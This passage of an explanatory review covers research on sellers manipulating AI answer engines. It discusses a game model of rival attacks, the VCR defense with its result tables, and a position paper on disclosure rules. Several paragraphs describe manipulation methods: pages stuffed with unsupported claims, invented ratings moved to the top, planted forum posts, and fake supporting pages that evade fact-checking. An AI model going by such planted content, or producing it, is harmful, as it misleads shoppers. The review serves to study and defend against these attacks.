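Nearly any established business values next month's dollar at more than 57 cents, so under the model honesty should be easy to sustain. But Tang and colleagues found a large network that appears to sell promotional articles, so the model probably leaves out something important. One likely problem is that it assumes each seller can see, at the end of every month, whether the other attacked. Real sellers see only rankings and citations, which vary by chance. If the rival needs two years to notice, ErgoChair collects $70 a month for two years before any retaliation. Hu acknowledges that imperfect monitoring would make cooperation harder.

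Hu also finds that a defense can backfire by making attacks less likely to succeed. The table applies the formulas to sellers who value a dollar received next month at 55 cents today. The last two columns show what all present and future profits are worth today.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Profit in the month of the first attack | Profit in each later month | Total from attacking | Total from honesty |
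|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $85.00 | $19.40 | $108.70 | $111.10 |
| 50% | $70.00 | $35.00 | $112.80 | $111.10 |
| 30% | $60.00 | $41.40 | $110.60 | $111.10 |

When attacks usually succeed, both sellers stay honest because attacking each other indefinitely would ruin the market. Reducing the success rate to 50% makes such a conflict less damaging, so attacking becomes worthwhile. Reducing it to 30% makes honesty more profitable again.

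This is a weak argument against improving defenses. With these numbers, cutting the success rate from 80% to 50% backfires only if sellers value next month's dollar at between about 53 and 57 cents and can't choose how strong an attack to use. If they could choose, they would pick a success rate of about 51% even when 80% was possible, and attacking would already be profitable before the defense improved. Hu also concludes from that case that capping the success rate achieves nothing unless the cap is below the rate attackers would choose anyway.

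Making attacks more expensive has no such drawback in the model. In the 50% row, an extra cost of 75 cents a month would be enough to make honesty more profitable, and a 1% monthly chance of a $75 penalty would add that much on average. But a penalty that never reaches the seller, as with an anonymous forum post, adds no cost.

Hu's estimates of real attack costs range from 0.015% to 45% of the profit at stake. At a 50% success rate, an attack on an honest rival stops being profitable even in the first month once it costs more than 25% of that profit. The estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, so we can't tell from them whether sellers in a real market would attack.

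### Rewarding facts as well as penalizing manipulation

*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models the platform's response, which Hu's game leaves out. In each round, a seller sees the platform's latest defense and rewrites its pages, then the platform compares the old and new versions and updates the defense. When the defense was a standard warning to the model, a simulated seller's pages accumulated unsupported claims over five rounds.

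The analysis suggests why penalties alone may fail. If good and manipulative pages share features, such as clear headings and confident claims, penalizing those features also hides good pages. The platform's best response is then to weaken the penalty, and nothing rewards sellers for adding useful information.

Xu and colleagues propose verifiable-content rewards (VCR). The platform gives each page a suspicion score based on how much the seller changed it and how closely it matches known manipulation patterns. A language model then counts the facts that the seller's rewrite makes more prominent and that the earlier version supports. The platform subtracts a credit for these facts from the score, up to a limit. In an example about earphones, the battery life and weight earn credit, but "industry-leading" does not. The platform shows pages with lower scores to the model earlier and removes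 none.

They compared VCR with three other defenses, using five candidate pages per question. The table gives their results for shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Defense | Share of the rewritten pages' visibility removed | Change in visibility from before the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to the model | 2.7% | −2.0% |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% |
| Deleting typical GEO phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% |
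| VCR | 14.4% | +2.2% |

Their main score adds the two columns, and VCR had the highest total in all nine combinations of model and question set. But the total can be positive only if the rewriting would have increased visibility without a defense. Calculating back from the table suggests that, without a defense, the rewrites made under VCR would have gained about 19%, compared with less than 1% for those made under the warning. VCR's high score therefore reflects more effective rewriting as well as better defense.

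That is a good outcome if the pages became more effective by becoming more informative. A language model gave pages rewritten under VCR an average quality score of 0.760, compared with 0.724 to 0.741 under the other defenses. The benefit to readers was smaller, with answers scoring 0.520 under VCR and 0.506 to 0.515 under the other defenses.

The reward to sellers was also small. In eight of the nine combinations, they were slightly less visible than before rewriting. Xu and colleagues treat changes within 5 percentage points as no change, but sellers would have little reason to rewrite for no gain. A stronger reward did raise sellers' visibility on shopping questions.

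The theoretical case for VCR covers only small changes around a stable outcome, with one platform and one group of sellers. It assumes that adding verifiable facts is useful to readers and unrelated to manipulation. In the experiments, facts and manipulation were almost uncorrelated.

A more practical problem is that VCR compares a rewrite only with the page's earlier version and doesn't check whether the claims are true. If ErgoChair's original page contained an invented laboratory rating, moving that rating to the top could earn credit. As Xu and colleagues describe the algorithm, a page with no recorded edit gets neither credit nor suspicion, so a newly planted forum post would keep a neutral score. Checking claims against other websites isn't a simple solution, because a substantial share of the fabrications escaped detection when an attacker created a supporting page elsewhere.

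### Concentration and disclosure

In their position paper, Wen and colleagues argue that better defenses won't remove the need for rules, because commercial influence can work through accurate content that breaks no policy.

They worry about concentration because, if many people rely on the same engine, a small change in its ranking can affect all their answers at once. They want engines to explain why an answer uses its sources and to offer alternative evidence. They also want regulators to require a general description of how each engine selects sources. Outside auditors could ask the same questions daily for two weeks and weekly after that. Wen and colleagues estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 queries would cost $50 to $300 for search alone, or up to $975 with answers from GPT-5.4.

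Citations don't let users fully check an answer because, as Wen and colleagues point out, users can't see which other sources the engine considered and left out. A shopper can read the magazine review behind a recommendation without learning that the engine also found three unfavorable ones.

Their other concern is undisclosed promotion. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires clear labels on paid advertisements. An answer engine can drop the label, for example by repeating praise from a sponsored review without mentioning the sponsor. Wen and colleagues want policymakers to extend FTC-style rules to answer engines and make clear that hidden commercial influence in an answer can count as deceptive marketing. In July 2026, Google added a guideline on fake reviews and incentivized reviews that don't disclose the incentive, but the guideline is in its documentation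 for review excerpts in search results, not in its rules for AI answers.

Wen and colleagues propose that an engine label an answer when a source it cites or relies on has a clear commercial signal, such as an affiliate link or a sponsorship tag in the page's code. The strongest objection is that the labels would be unreliable. A sensitive system would label independent reviews as promotion, while a cautious one would miss paid content. Labels may also make people distrust accurate information. Wen and colleagues accept that errors are unavoidable and would label only the clearest cases, after testing how users respond to different wordings.

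Their answer reduces false alarms but can give sellers more reason to hide sponsorship. If ErgoChair tags its sponsored reviews and a rival hides the payments for its own, only ErgoChair's get a label. If the label makes buyers trust ErgoChair less, its honesty puts it at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues warn that sellers who hide their motives can outperform those who advertise openly. They propose demoting or excluding sources with undisclosed influence, but the platform would first have to find out who paid for them.
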